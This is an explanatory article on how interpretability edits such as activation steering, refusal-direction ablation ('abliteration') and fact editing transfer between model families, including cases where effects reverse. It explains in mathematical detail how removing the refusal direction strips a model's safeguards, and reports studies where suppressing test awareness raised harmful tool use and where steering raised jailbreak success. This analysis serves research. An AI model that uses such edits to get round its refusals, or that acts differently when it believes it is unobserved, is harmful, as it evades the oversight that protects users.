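# When the same interpretability-based edit has opposite effects in different model families

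## How edits to a model's internals work

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compares two chat models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, with edited copies of each. The same publisher made both copies by removing the internal direction behind refusals. On the same forecasting task, this edit lowered Gemma's average stated confidence by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised Qwen's by 0.109.

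Interpretability research studies what the numbers inside a neural network do. These numbers are the weights, which are set during training, and the activations, which the model computes for each text it processes. An interpretability-based edit is a deliberate change to either, based on a finding about the model's internals. People use edits to make a model refuse less, answer more truthfully, or change its answer to one factual question. They would like to say that an edit that worked in one model will do the same in another. Whether that claim is well defined depends on what the edit changes and on what "the same" means between two different networks.

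### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In a transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

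vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running total of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

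Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can edit it by adding a vector. If the vector is added at layer 14, every later layer processes it exactly as if an earlier block had added it. The stream has a separate value at every layer and token position, so a description of an edit is incomplete unless it specifies the layers and positions being edited.

### Finding a direction

A direction is a vector in activation space that goes with some concept or behaviour. The usual way to find one is to take a difference of means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, recorded the residual stream at a given layer and position, averaged it within each set, and subtracted:

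r = (mean over harmful prompts) − (mean over harmless prompts)

r includes any average difference between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the researcher intended it, while features they share, such as being short English instructions, cancel out. If the harmful prompts also happened to be longer, r would partly reflect prompt length.

Arditi and colleagues used this subtraction to compute a candidate vector for every layer and every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They then tested the candidates on held-out prompts and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best produced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. This search can select different layers and positions in different models.

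There are also other ways to choose a concept's direction besides the difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared the difference of means in three models with directions tuned to detect a concept as reliably as possible. For truthfulness, the best detector changed behaviour only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did when their side effects were equal. A direction that detects a concept well may therefore be poorly suited to changing it, and two studies of "the truthfulness direction" may have edited different directions.

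### Adding a direction and removing one

Steering adds a multiple of a direction while the model runs. With h for the residual stream at some layer and position, v for the direction and α for the strength,

h′ = h + αv

A negative α moves the activations in the opposite direction. Arditi and colleagues added r with α = 1 at every token position, but only at the layer r came from.

Ablation removes a direction. First scale r to length 1 and call the result r̂. The dot product r̂·h then measures how far h extends along the direction, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

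h′ = h − (r̂·h) r̂

Arditi and colleagues did this after every block in every layer, since otherwise a later block could write the component back in.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Take an activation h = (2, 1).

- Steering with α = 1 and v = r gives (5, 5).
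- For ablation, r̂·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of this with r̂ is 0, as it should be.

Ablating the steered activation (5, 5) also gives (0.8, −0.6), because the steered and unsteered activations differ only along r and ablation removes that difference. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation shifts each one by the amount needed to bring its component along r̂ to zero. Ablation meant to remove refusal therefore lowers the component where it is positive and raises it where it is negative. For example, the activation (1, −2) has a component of −1 along r̂, so ablation moves it to (1.6, −1.2), which is further along the refusal direction.

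Ablation can also go into the weights, so that nobody has to intervene while the model runs. Let W be a matrix whose output a block adds to the residual stream. Replace it with

W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

which applies the ablation formula to each column of W. If the columns are (2, 1) and (0, 1), they become (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.48, 0.36). Both are perpendicular to r̂, so any mixture of them is too, and the block can no longer write anything along r̂. Arditi and colleagues changed every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the initial token vectors, along with any constant terms. A sum of things with no component along r̂ has no component along r̂ either, so the rewritten model behaves exactly like the original under ablation at every step.

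### How ablation became popular

Arditi and colleagues tested the effect of editing one direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

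The weight version was easy to copy because it needs only a few hundred prompts and some linear algebra, with no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Maxime Labonne popularized it in a 2024 blog post under the name "abliteration", which now means removing the refusal direction from a model's weights so that it refuses less. According to Fafuła, a publisher called huihui-ai maintains the largest public catalogue of models edited this way. Many people who run an "uncensored" model are therefore using an edit that came from interpretability research, and they usually assume that nothing else about the model has changed.

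The 2024 result was less uniform than the paper's title suggests. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 7B complied 22.6 percent of the time with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) and 79.9 percent without it. The edited Qwen 7B complied 79.2 percent of the time with its system prompt and 74.8 percent without it. Later work also complicates the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although they have similar effects when used for steering. The ablation results were less clear-cut, with several refusal components remaining.

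Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, use refusal to illustrate the limits of evidence from interventions. If intervening on an activation changes refusal, they argue, one may conclude that it does so under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new ways of tricking the model. The same caution seems right for new models, which depart further from the tested conditions than new prompts do.

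### Editing a stored fact

Other edits target single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model recalls a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They scrambled the subject's name so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered it. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, much of the effect came from restoring feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

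They therefore treated the second weight matrix of such a block as a lookup table. An internal vector k, produced when the model processes "Space Needle", serves as the key, and the block's output v = Wk carries the associated facts. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while disturbing its other predictions about the subject as little as possible. Then they changed W so that the old key returns the new value:

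W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, as required. The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and limits how much the edit changes other stored associations. After edits with this method, called ROME, GPT-2 XL reproduced the edited statement 99.8 percent of the time on a standard test.

*ALOE* (2026) reports that in long runs of up to 1,301 edits, ROME and its successor MEMIT lost almost all their efficacy on a benchmark of counterfactual statements in two Llama models. The newer editor AlphaEdit did better, but its results varied between model families. The layer, the key, the value and C all come from the model being edited, so, as with steering, the procedure carries over to a second model but the numbers must be computed again.

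### Why a vector does not carry over as it stands

The most obvious obstacle to moving an edit vector between models is a difference in width. The small research model Pythia-70m has a residual stream 512 numbers wide, so a vector from it cannot be added to one that is 4,096 wide.

Equal widths don't help much, because the coordinates of the residual stream are close to arbitrary. Every block reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If the whole space is rotated and those matrices are adjusted to match, the model computes the same function with different internal values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a small model, and its prediction error barely changed. They also note that in practice a few coordinates take unusually large values, probably as a by-product of the standard training algorithm,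 but the model doesn't seem to need them.

In the two-dimensional example, a second model might hold the same information rotated by 90 degrees. Its refusal direction would then be (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the first model's (0.6, 0.8), so copying the first model's vector would push the second model in a direction unrelated to refusal. If the rotation were 180 degrees, the copied vector would point opposite to the second model's refusal direction, and a careless experimenter would report that the same edit had the opposite effect.

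Separately trained models do seem to differ in this way. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random starting point and found that their internal coordinates were related by what looked like a random rotation. Steering vectors copied without correction disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the source's. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiment measured only the size of the disturbance, so it is evidence that the copied vectors didn't work as intended, not that they reversed the models' behaviour. The models were also very small, but at any size, the sign of an effect from a vector copied without correction is uninformative.

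### Three senses of "the same edit"

The numbers in an edit can't be the same for two models, so people who say they applied the same edit to both may mean any of three other things.

Making "the same edit" to two models may mean refitting the same procedure to each one. Arditi and colleagues ran one procedure on 13 models and got 13 different vectors. The prompts, the formula and the rule for choosing a layer stayed the same. Fafuła's comparison uses "the same edit" in this sense, but it partly assumes that both models received the same treatment, because the huihui-ai procedure is not fully public and the evidence is that both models came from the same publisher.

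Researchers who apply the same edit to two models may have transferred a vector from one to the other, using a map learned from both models' activations on the same texts. Sadeghi and Becker did this among three model families, and *VERS* (2026) did it from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones, tuning the strength separately for each. Even language and vision models have representations that approximately match after a rotation, according to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), so models share structure that such maps can use. But if a transferred vector fails, the map may be the cause.

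Researchers may instead have matched the change by its immediate effect, inside the model or in its output. The same α can have very different effects in two models because their activations differ in scale. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the variance of activations within a class, averaged over dimensions, is about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so a push that would overwhelm Llama could be negligible in Gemma. Researchers can account for this inside the model by setting the push as a fraction of the activation's length. They can also use the output, adjusting the strength until the edit shifts the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by a fixed amount. Sadeghi and Becker use both methods, but they set that amount separately for each model, so their comparison equalizes the disturbance across directions within a model but not between models.

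The same pair of models can show a reversal under one of these senses but not another. For example, a refitted recipe might lower a behaviour in one model and raise it in the other only because the edit was ten times as strong in one of them. The reversal would then disappear once the edits were equally strong.

### Families and effects

A model family is a set of models that share the central parts of their training recipe, usually because one developer made them as part of the same generation. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters are one family. Arditi and colleagues list Llama 3 as a separate family, though Meta made both.

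The effect of an edit is the edited outcome minus the unedited one, in the same model and on the same inputs:

effect = Y(edited) − Y(unedited)

Y can be any measured outcome, such as the share of requests refused or the average stated confidence. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of these methods, defines the effect of intervening on a model component in the same way. The subtraction removes each model's baseline tendencies. If a model states high confidence in everything, for example, that tendency raises both terms and cancels out. A sign reversal therefore means that the edit raises Y in one model and lowers it in another, whatever their starting levels.

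An on-target effect is a change in the behaviour that an edit was designed to alter, and an off-target effect is a change in any other behaviour. Abliteration targets refusal, so a change in stated confidence is off-target. In Fafuła's comparison, abliteration reduced refusal in both model families. On a small check of six sensitive prompts, the original models nearly always refused, while the abliterated ones refused between 0 and 17 percent of the time. Only the effect on stated confidence went in opposite directions in the two families, and it was measured on a task that none of the models refused.

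## Cases where one edit moved two models in opposite directions

### Abliteration and stated confidence

In the forecasting task in Fafuła's comparison, each model played the research director of a fund and made a weekly bet on whether a company's shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would go up or down. Every model read the same briefs from four analysts and the same debate transcript, which Fafuła had saved from an existing fund simulation. The reply had to contain the bet, a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a one-sentence "confession" arguing against the model's own decision.

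The test covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, from March to July 2026. It compared Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an edited copy of each, all running on the same software with the same Polish prompt. Each model made every decision five times, for 5,400 decisions per model and 21,600 in total. Fafuła chose weekly share prices because they are nearly as unpredictable as a coin flip. No model can predict them well through skill, so a steady gap between an original model and its edited copy has to be a difference in inclination.

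Before collecting any data, Fafuła preregistered three predictions: the abliterated models would bet on a rise more often, give fewer answers with a confidence of 0.45 or below, and use fewer words of doubt in their confessions. Only the first was properly tested, and it held in both families. The second couldn't be tested properly because at most 0.2 percent of any model's answers had a confidence that low. For the third, Fafuła fixed the list of doubt words only after the run and therefore treats the result as exploratory.

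The three predictions did not cover mean confidence, so its reversal is also exploratory. The one confirmed prediction was about an outcome that moved in the same direction in both families.

| Change after abliteration (95% interval) | Gemma | Qwen | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) | Preregistered |
| Mean stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) | Exploratory |
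| Length of confession | +4.0 words (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 words (7.1 to 7.7) | Exploratory |
| Choice of the one-week horizon | −0.24 points (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) | Exploratory |
| Uncertainty words per 100 | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) | Exploratory |
| Concessions ("although", "but") per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) | Exploratory |
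| Uncertainty words and concessions together | +0.43 (0.27 to 0.58) | −1.17 (−1.32 to −1.03) | Exploratory |

The two intervals for mean confidence lie on opposite sides of zero, so chance variation between weeks is unlikely to explain the difference in sign. But Qwen's confidence rose about 14 times as much as Gemma's fell, and Gemma's drop of 0.008 seems very small.

Gemma's change looks less trivial in the distribution of its answers, where the share with a confidence of 0.60 or below grew from 16 to 30 percent. A shift like that can barely affect the mean. If 14 percent of the answers moved from 0.65 to 0.60, the mean would fall by only 0.007. So the edit may have lowered the confidence of a sizeable minority of Gemma's answers by one small step. However, Fafuła chose the 0.60 cutoff after seeing the data, and it isn't useful for Qwen, which gave almost no answers that low before or after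 the edit.

The outcome that reversed was the models' self-reported confidence, which didn't track how consistently they bet. In all four models, agreement between bets across the five repetitions of a decision was between 91 and 95 percent. Abliterated Gemma reported less confidence than the original but was no more likely to change its bet when asked again.

The last row of the table contains a second reversal, which Fafuła doesn't count as one. If uncertainty words and concessions go into a single doubt score, abliteration raised the score in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen. In both families, however, uncertainty words became rarer and concessions more common. The gain in concessions outweighed the loss of uncertainty words in Gemma but not in Qwen. Someone who had measured only the total would have reported that abliteration makes one model more doubtful and the other less, and would have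 missed the changes the two models shared. Stated confidence is a single number and can't be broken down this way, but many outcomes in this field are composite scores.

### Whether the base model explains the reversal

Fafuła concludes that the reversal comes from the difference between the base models, Gemma and Qwen, reasoning that the method was the same because one publisher, huihui-ai, made both edited copies.

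Part of this is sound, because the two edited files almost certainly differ from their originals in the way the table shows. Fafuła compared each model with its own edited copy, which excludes the effect of its family's general habits, and found similar results for the 20 large companies and in a replication with 40 mid-sized ones. A faulty template garbled Gemma's prompt in an early run, so Fafuła discarded that run and collected the model's answers again.

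The inference from the files to the base models is weaker because it assumes that both models received the same treatment. The publisher's procedure is only partly public, and it may have used different prompts, layers or settings for each model. Even an identical procedure can remove more from one model than from another. The check on six sensitive prompts confirms that both copies mostly stopped refusing, but it doesn't show whether either edit did far more than necessary.

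The edit may have done more general damage to Gemma than to Qwen. Fafuła asked each model to name an event that would make it reverse its bet. The original Gemma gave a concrete price or level 95 percent of the time and the abliterated copy 85 percent, while both Qwen models always did. Fafuła judges Gemma's drop too small to explain the main effects, which seems right for the 12-point rise in optimism. It is less clear for the 0.008 drop in confidence, which slight damage unrelated to refusal might explain.

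A more basic problem is that Fafuła tested only one edited copy per family. The intervals in the table come from resampling the 18 weeks, so they indicate how much the result might change with other weeks, but not with another abliteration of the same model. If abliterating Gemma again with a new sample of harmful prompts raised confidence by 0.01, the reversal would disappear. Fafuła also did not test copies with an unrelated direction removed, so we don't know whether the change in confidence is specific to removing the refusal direction.

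Fafuła also cites the reversal as evidence against the idea that uncensored models simply speak more freely. If that were true, abliteration should raise confidence in every model, but it didn't in Gemma. This argument depends heavily on Gemma's 0.008. A better reason to doubt the idea is that the original models never refused the task, so the edit had no obvious restraint to remove.

The base model still seems the most likely cause of the difference. To show this, someone would have to apply a published recipe several times to each model and find that the effect on each model keeps the same sign. Fafuła suggests at least adding models abliterated by a second author.

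### Suppressing test awareness

The other reversal concerns a more consequential outcome, whether a model carries out a harmful task. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of them, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, are from Alibaba. The third, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ("Distill-Qwen" below), is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on output from its own R1 model. Reasoning models sometimes remark that the user may be testing them, and Abdelnabi and Salem studied how the models' behaviour changes when an edit makes this thought rarer or more common.

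The researchers built the edit separately for each model. They first collected the model's reasoning on harmful requests, some mentioning plausible websites and others obviously invented ones. A second language model marked passages where the reasoning touched on being tested ("aware") and passages that dealt only with the task. The researchers averaged the activations over each passage and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds, which it did correctly for 93 to 95 percent of new passages. The classifier's weights for "aware" form a vector m.

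The edit uses m to change the feed-forward blocks. Each row w of a block's first weight matrix determines what one neuron responds to. Abdelnabi and Salem found the 800 rows across all layers that pointed most nearly in the direction of m, and replaced each of them with

w′ = w + αm

A positive α makes these neurons respond more strongly to the "being tested" component of the activations, and a negative α makes them respond less. The experiments used values of α below 0.07 to promote awareness and as low as −0.35 to suppress it.

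Suppression and promotion each changed the targeted behavior in the same direction in all three models. On held-out requests of the same kind, suppression cut the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a test from 17.7 to 0.8 percent in QwQ, from 22.9 to 6.2 percent in Qwen3 and from 11.7 to 0.9 percent in Distill-Qwen. Promotion raised it to 57.9, 44.7 and 27.9 percent, respectively. This fits *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which reports that steering toward the same concept made Olmo3 and Qwen3 models mention evaluation more often, though the size of the increase varied by model.

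To measure harmful behaviour, Abdelnabi and Salem wrote 150 pairs of tasks with the help of another language model. Each task asked the model being tested to use a software tool to do something harmful, such as forging an academic transcript. The transcript was from Stanford University in the "real" version and from "Test University" in the "hypothetical" version. They counted a model as complying if its reply contained a filled-in call to the tool.

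| Share of harmful tasks carried out | Version | Unedited | Awareness suppressed | Awareness promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Hypothetical | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Hypothetical | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Hypothetical | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

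Suppressing test awareness made QwQ and Distill-Qwen carry out fewer harmful tasks and made Qwen3 carry out about twice as many. Promoting test awareness raised compliance in every case.

Abdelnabi and Salem report no intervals, but their percentages can be converted to approximate numbers of tasks. On the real tasks, Distill-Qwen's fall is about four tasks out of 150, too few to be strong evidence, and QwQ's is about 11. On the hypothetical versions, QwQ carried out about 25 fewer tasks and Qwen3 about 46 more, which is the most convincing contrast in the table. The real and hypothetical versions are the same tasks with different names in them, so their results aren't independent confirmations.

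Suppressing and promoting thoughts about being tested both raised compliance in Qwen3. In the other two models, the two edits had opposite effects, as one would expect if such thoughts make a model more willing to comply. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that these thoughts had been holding unedited Qwen3 back from harmful actions, so suppressing them raised compliance. If so, promoting them should have lowered compliance, but it rose slightly, by 2.1 points on real tasks and 4.7 on hypothetical ones. These increases amount to only about three and seven tasks, so they may be noise. The suppressing edit, which was allowed a larger strength, may instead have damaged something else in Qwen3, such as its tendency to refuse. Testing a random edit of the same size would help to distinguish the two explanations.

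The evidence for the reversal also comes from this one set of tasks alone. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models complied with the original requests or with those in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They suspect, plausibly, that the judging model was bad at recognizing partial compliance, whereas a tool call is either there or not.

All three models belong to the Qwen line. Someone who had tested only QwQ and Distill-Qwen and concluded that suppressing test awareness makes "Qwen models" safer would have been badly wrong about Qwen3. So an edit can have opposite effects within what people usually call a model family. The reversal might still fall between families if each generation counts as its own family, because QwQ and Distill-Qwen both start from the Qwen2.5 generation and Qwen3 comes after it. Three models are too few to tell whether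 generation is related to the direction of the effect.

### Near cases

Clear reversals are very rare. Fafuła's is exploratory, and the effect is very small in one of the two models. Abdelnabi and Salem report theirs without uncertainty intervals. Neither study repeated the edit on the same model. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 that edited several models mostly found that effects kept the same direction across models or disappeared.

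The closest thing to a third case is a result on sycophancy. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked models trivia questions, objected to correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. They computed a direction from the difference between switching and holding firm, and ablated it. The rate of switching fell by 4.8 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B (interval −8.3 to −1.2). It rose by 1.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but the interval (−2.0 to +4.8) includes zero.

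Although the two effects have opposite signs, Llama's interval contains zero, so the evidence is for an effect that is present in Qwen and absent, or at least smaller, in Llama. Llama's direction was also worse at distinguishing switching from holding firm. It scored 0.710 and Qwen's scored 0.778, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama's score was barely above the minimum of 0.70 that Aamir and Bin Adil had set in advance. They attribute the difference in effects to this, arguing that a direction that barely detects the behaviour doesn't control it.

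The same study does contain a sign reversal between families, but it came from a change of prompt, not an edit. Aamir and Bin Adil compared a plain objection ("Are you certain about that?") with an emotional one. Qwen2.5-7B switched its answer only after the plain objection on 49 questions, and only after the emotional one on 15. For Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers were 19 and 45.

Their earlier work had found the strongest version of this contrast in a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the emotional objection was four times as likely to be the only one that worked. With five wordings of each objection instead of one, the numbers became 35 and 30 and the effect disappeared, so the earlier result had depended on the particular sentences used. The confidence reversal could have the same problem, since Fafuła used one prompt throughout and nobody knows whether the sign would stay the same with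 a different wording.

In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a "pain" direction made models express distress, but removing it left their responses to hostile scenarios essentially unchanged in 24 of 25 models. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, which sometimes took the hostility as a joke after the direction was removed. Removal affected one model and not the others, so the result is a reason to be careful with generalizations but not an example of a reversal.

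Emotion steering is the best evidence that intended effects usually have the same sign across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) covers nine models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen lines. Steering toward calm, hostility, happiness or desperation raised the internal activation for that emotion in all nine, and steering against calm lowered it, although the sizes of the effects differed enormously. This measure is quite close to the edit, so the result is weaker evidence than nine consistent changes in behaviour would be.

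### Why reversals turn up in side effects

In both reversals, the outcome that reversed was off-target, and the target behaviour changed as intended in every model. This may be partly because researchers usually test several directions and keep the ones that do what they want, as Arditi and colleagues did when they chose a refusal direction. An edit that moved its target the wrong way would be discarded before the comparison.

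In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They accepted a direction only if steering with it moved its own behaviour the right way, and rejected it if it caused a significant shift the wrong way anywhere. Between 47 and 52 directions passed in each model. The rest may have been ineffective, or they may include reversals, which this filter would always exclude.

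A model's baseline can also leave the targeted behavior room to move in only one direction. A chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request can hardly refuse more of them after abliteration. Before an edit to a stored fact, a model almost never states the new fact, so the edit can fail but can't make that statement much rarer. A reversal from editing facts would have to show up elsewhere, such as in what the model says about related facts.

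Off-target outcomes have no such protection, and there are many of them. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy or openness, then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) succeeded. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

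In five of the six models, the more closely a trait's vector aligned with the model's refusal direction, the more steering with it protected the model, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95 for one type of attack. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation was 0.15, indistinguishable from zero. The three larger Qwen2.5 models all followed the pattern, so this exception also occurs within a family. The result doesn't show that the effect reverses in Qwen2.5-3B, but we can't assume that a trait that reliably weakens the other models will weaken this one.

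Some apparent reversals may also occur because pushing a model in any direction can change its behavior. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors built to make a model perform a particular task with other directions of equal length. In a Llama model, the task vector scored 0.824 on a normalized scale of effect, and the comparison directions ranged from −0.316 to 0.085. In a Qwen model, the task vector scored 0.544, and three of the comparison directions scored slightly higher, at 0.612 to 0.665.

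The two models worked on different tasks, so the opposite signs of some comparison directions don't count as a reversal. The Qwen result is still a reason for caution about the two main cases, because if unrelated directions can move an outcome as much as the intended one, a change after an edit may have little to do with the concept the edit targeted.

Measuring how common reversals are requires data on many side effects, measured in the same way in several models. Ong and colleagues have already collected such data. They measured the effect of every accepted direction on all 67 behaviours, and between a third and a half of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. In all three models, about 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model becomes either more elaborate, with more examples and suggestions, or more terse. Side effects in this pattern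 may well keep their sign from one model to the next.

Safety behaviours are a better place to look for reversals, because their side effects largely followed the common pattern in Qwen2.5-7B but mostly didn't in the two Gemma models. Ong and colleagues don't compare the signs of the effects between models, but they have released the tables of effects for all three, each with more than a thousand significant entries. Anyone could use these tables to count how often the same direction raises a behaviour in Gemma and lowers it in Qwen.

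## How widely effect sizes vary across models

Reversals are the extreme case. More often, a method that works in one model works less well in another, or does nothing. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) studied how often this happens. It took three steering methods that earlier papers had tested on a few models and ran them on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

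Whether an effect is weak, absent or reversed matters in practice. If an edit works in the intended direction in every model, someone applying it to a new model only has to find the right strength. If the edit has no effect in that model, no strength will help, and if the effect is reversed, increasing the strength makes the result worse.

### DoLa in ten models

The aim of the first method, DoLa, is to make a model more factual. It relies on the logit lens, a way of reading a model's provisional prediction partway through its layers. It applies the model's last step, the conversion to next-token probabilities, to the residual stream at an earlier layer. DoLa's inventors reasoned that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be correct. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones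 and scores each candidate token by

score = log (final probability / earlier probability)

DoLa drops tokens below a probability cutoff and converts the scores back into probabilities. Suppose "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and "London" from 0.4 to 0.5. The ordinary model ranks London first, but DoLa ranks Paris first because its probability quadrupled. DoLa relies on the same kind of finding about a model's internals as an edit does, though it isn't strictly an edit because it leaves the activations and weights unchanged.

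Da Silva and colleagues tried it on ten models with two multiple-choice tests. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong. FACTOR checks whether a model assigns the highest probability to the correct continuation of a news passage.

| Accuracy without and with DoLa | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
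| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa helped two of the ten models, made no difference in five and hurt three. Only Llama 7B gained on both tests, and Llama is the only family for which the original DoLa paper reported results. Pythia gained three points on one test and lost three on the other.

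Most of these changes are small. TruthfulQA has about 800 questions, so two points is about 16 questions. Llama 7B's gain of about 50 questions and Qwen 2 72B's loss of about 40 are harder to dismiss, although the paper gives no confidence intervals. Da Silva and colleagues tried about nine settings per model and reported the one with the highest TruthfulQA score. This makes the loss more striking than the gain, because even the best setting for Qwen 2 72B scored lower than the unedited model.

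The paper's appendix gives different starting scores from the main results for a few models. For Qwen 2 7B, this turns a two-point loss into a two-point gain. The loss is probably right, because the appendix's three starting scores for this model match, to four decimals, the scores DoLa got with another setting, which looks like a copying error. For Llama 3 70B, the appendix shows a loss of 1.5 points where the main results show no change.

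DoLa raised its target outcome in Llama 7B and lowered it in Qwen 2 72B, the closest case to an on-target reversal. A second TruthfulQA score measures the share of probability that goes to the correct answers, out of all the answers listed. DoLa changed this score substantially in only four models. It rose from 0.41 to 0.52 in Llama 7B and from 0.37 to 0.52 in Pythia, and it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 in Qwen 2 7B and from 0.63 to 0.46 in Qwen 2 72B. All four ended up near one half. DoLa may simply make these models less decisive, which would help a model that favors wrong answers and hurt one that favors right ones. If so, the sign of the effect depends on the model's starting score, and its family matters only indirectly.

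Da Silva and colleagues have a different explanation for why the edit had no effect in many models. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until the same layer, where both jumped. Comparing that layer with earlier ones therefore does little to identify the right answer.

### Vectors that stand in for examples

Language models can often infer a task from examples. Given "hot → cold, big → small, wet →", most will answer "dry". The other two methods are meant to capture what the examples contribute in a vector, which researchers then use on a prompt without examples. Both grew out of activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation from one run of a model into another run to see what changes.

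A task vector is the residual stream at one layer after the model has read five examples. Researchers substitute it for the residual stream at the same layer when the model processes a new word without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of certain attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block. To choose the heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts with ten examples, then find which averages do most to restore the right answer when the examples in a prompt are uninformative. They add the function vector to the residual stream.

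Da Silva and colleagues used 11 tasks: giving antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and translating words between English and four other languages in both directions. They scored each vector by dividing the model's accuracy with the vector and no examples by the same model's accuracy with five examples.

| Share of model–task combinations that passed | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
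|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

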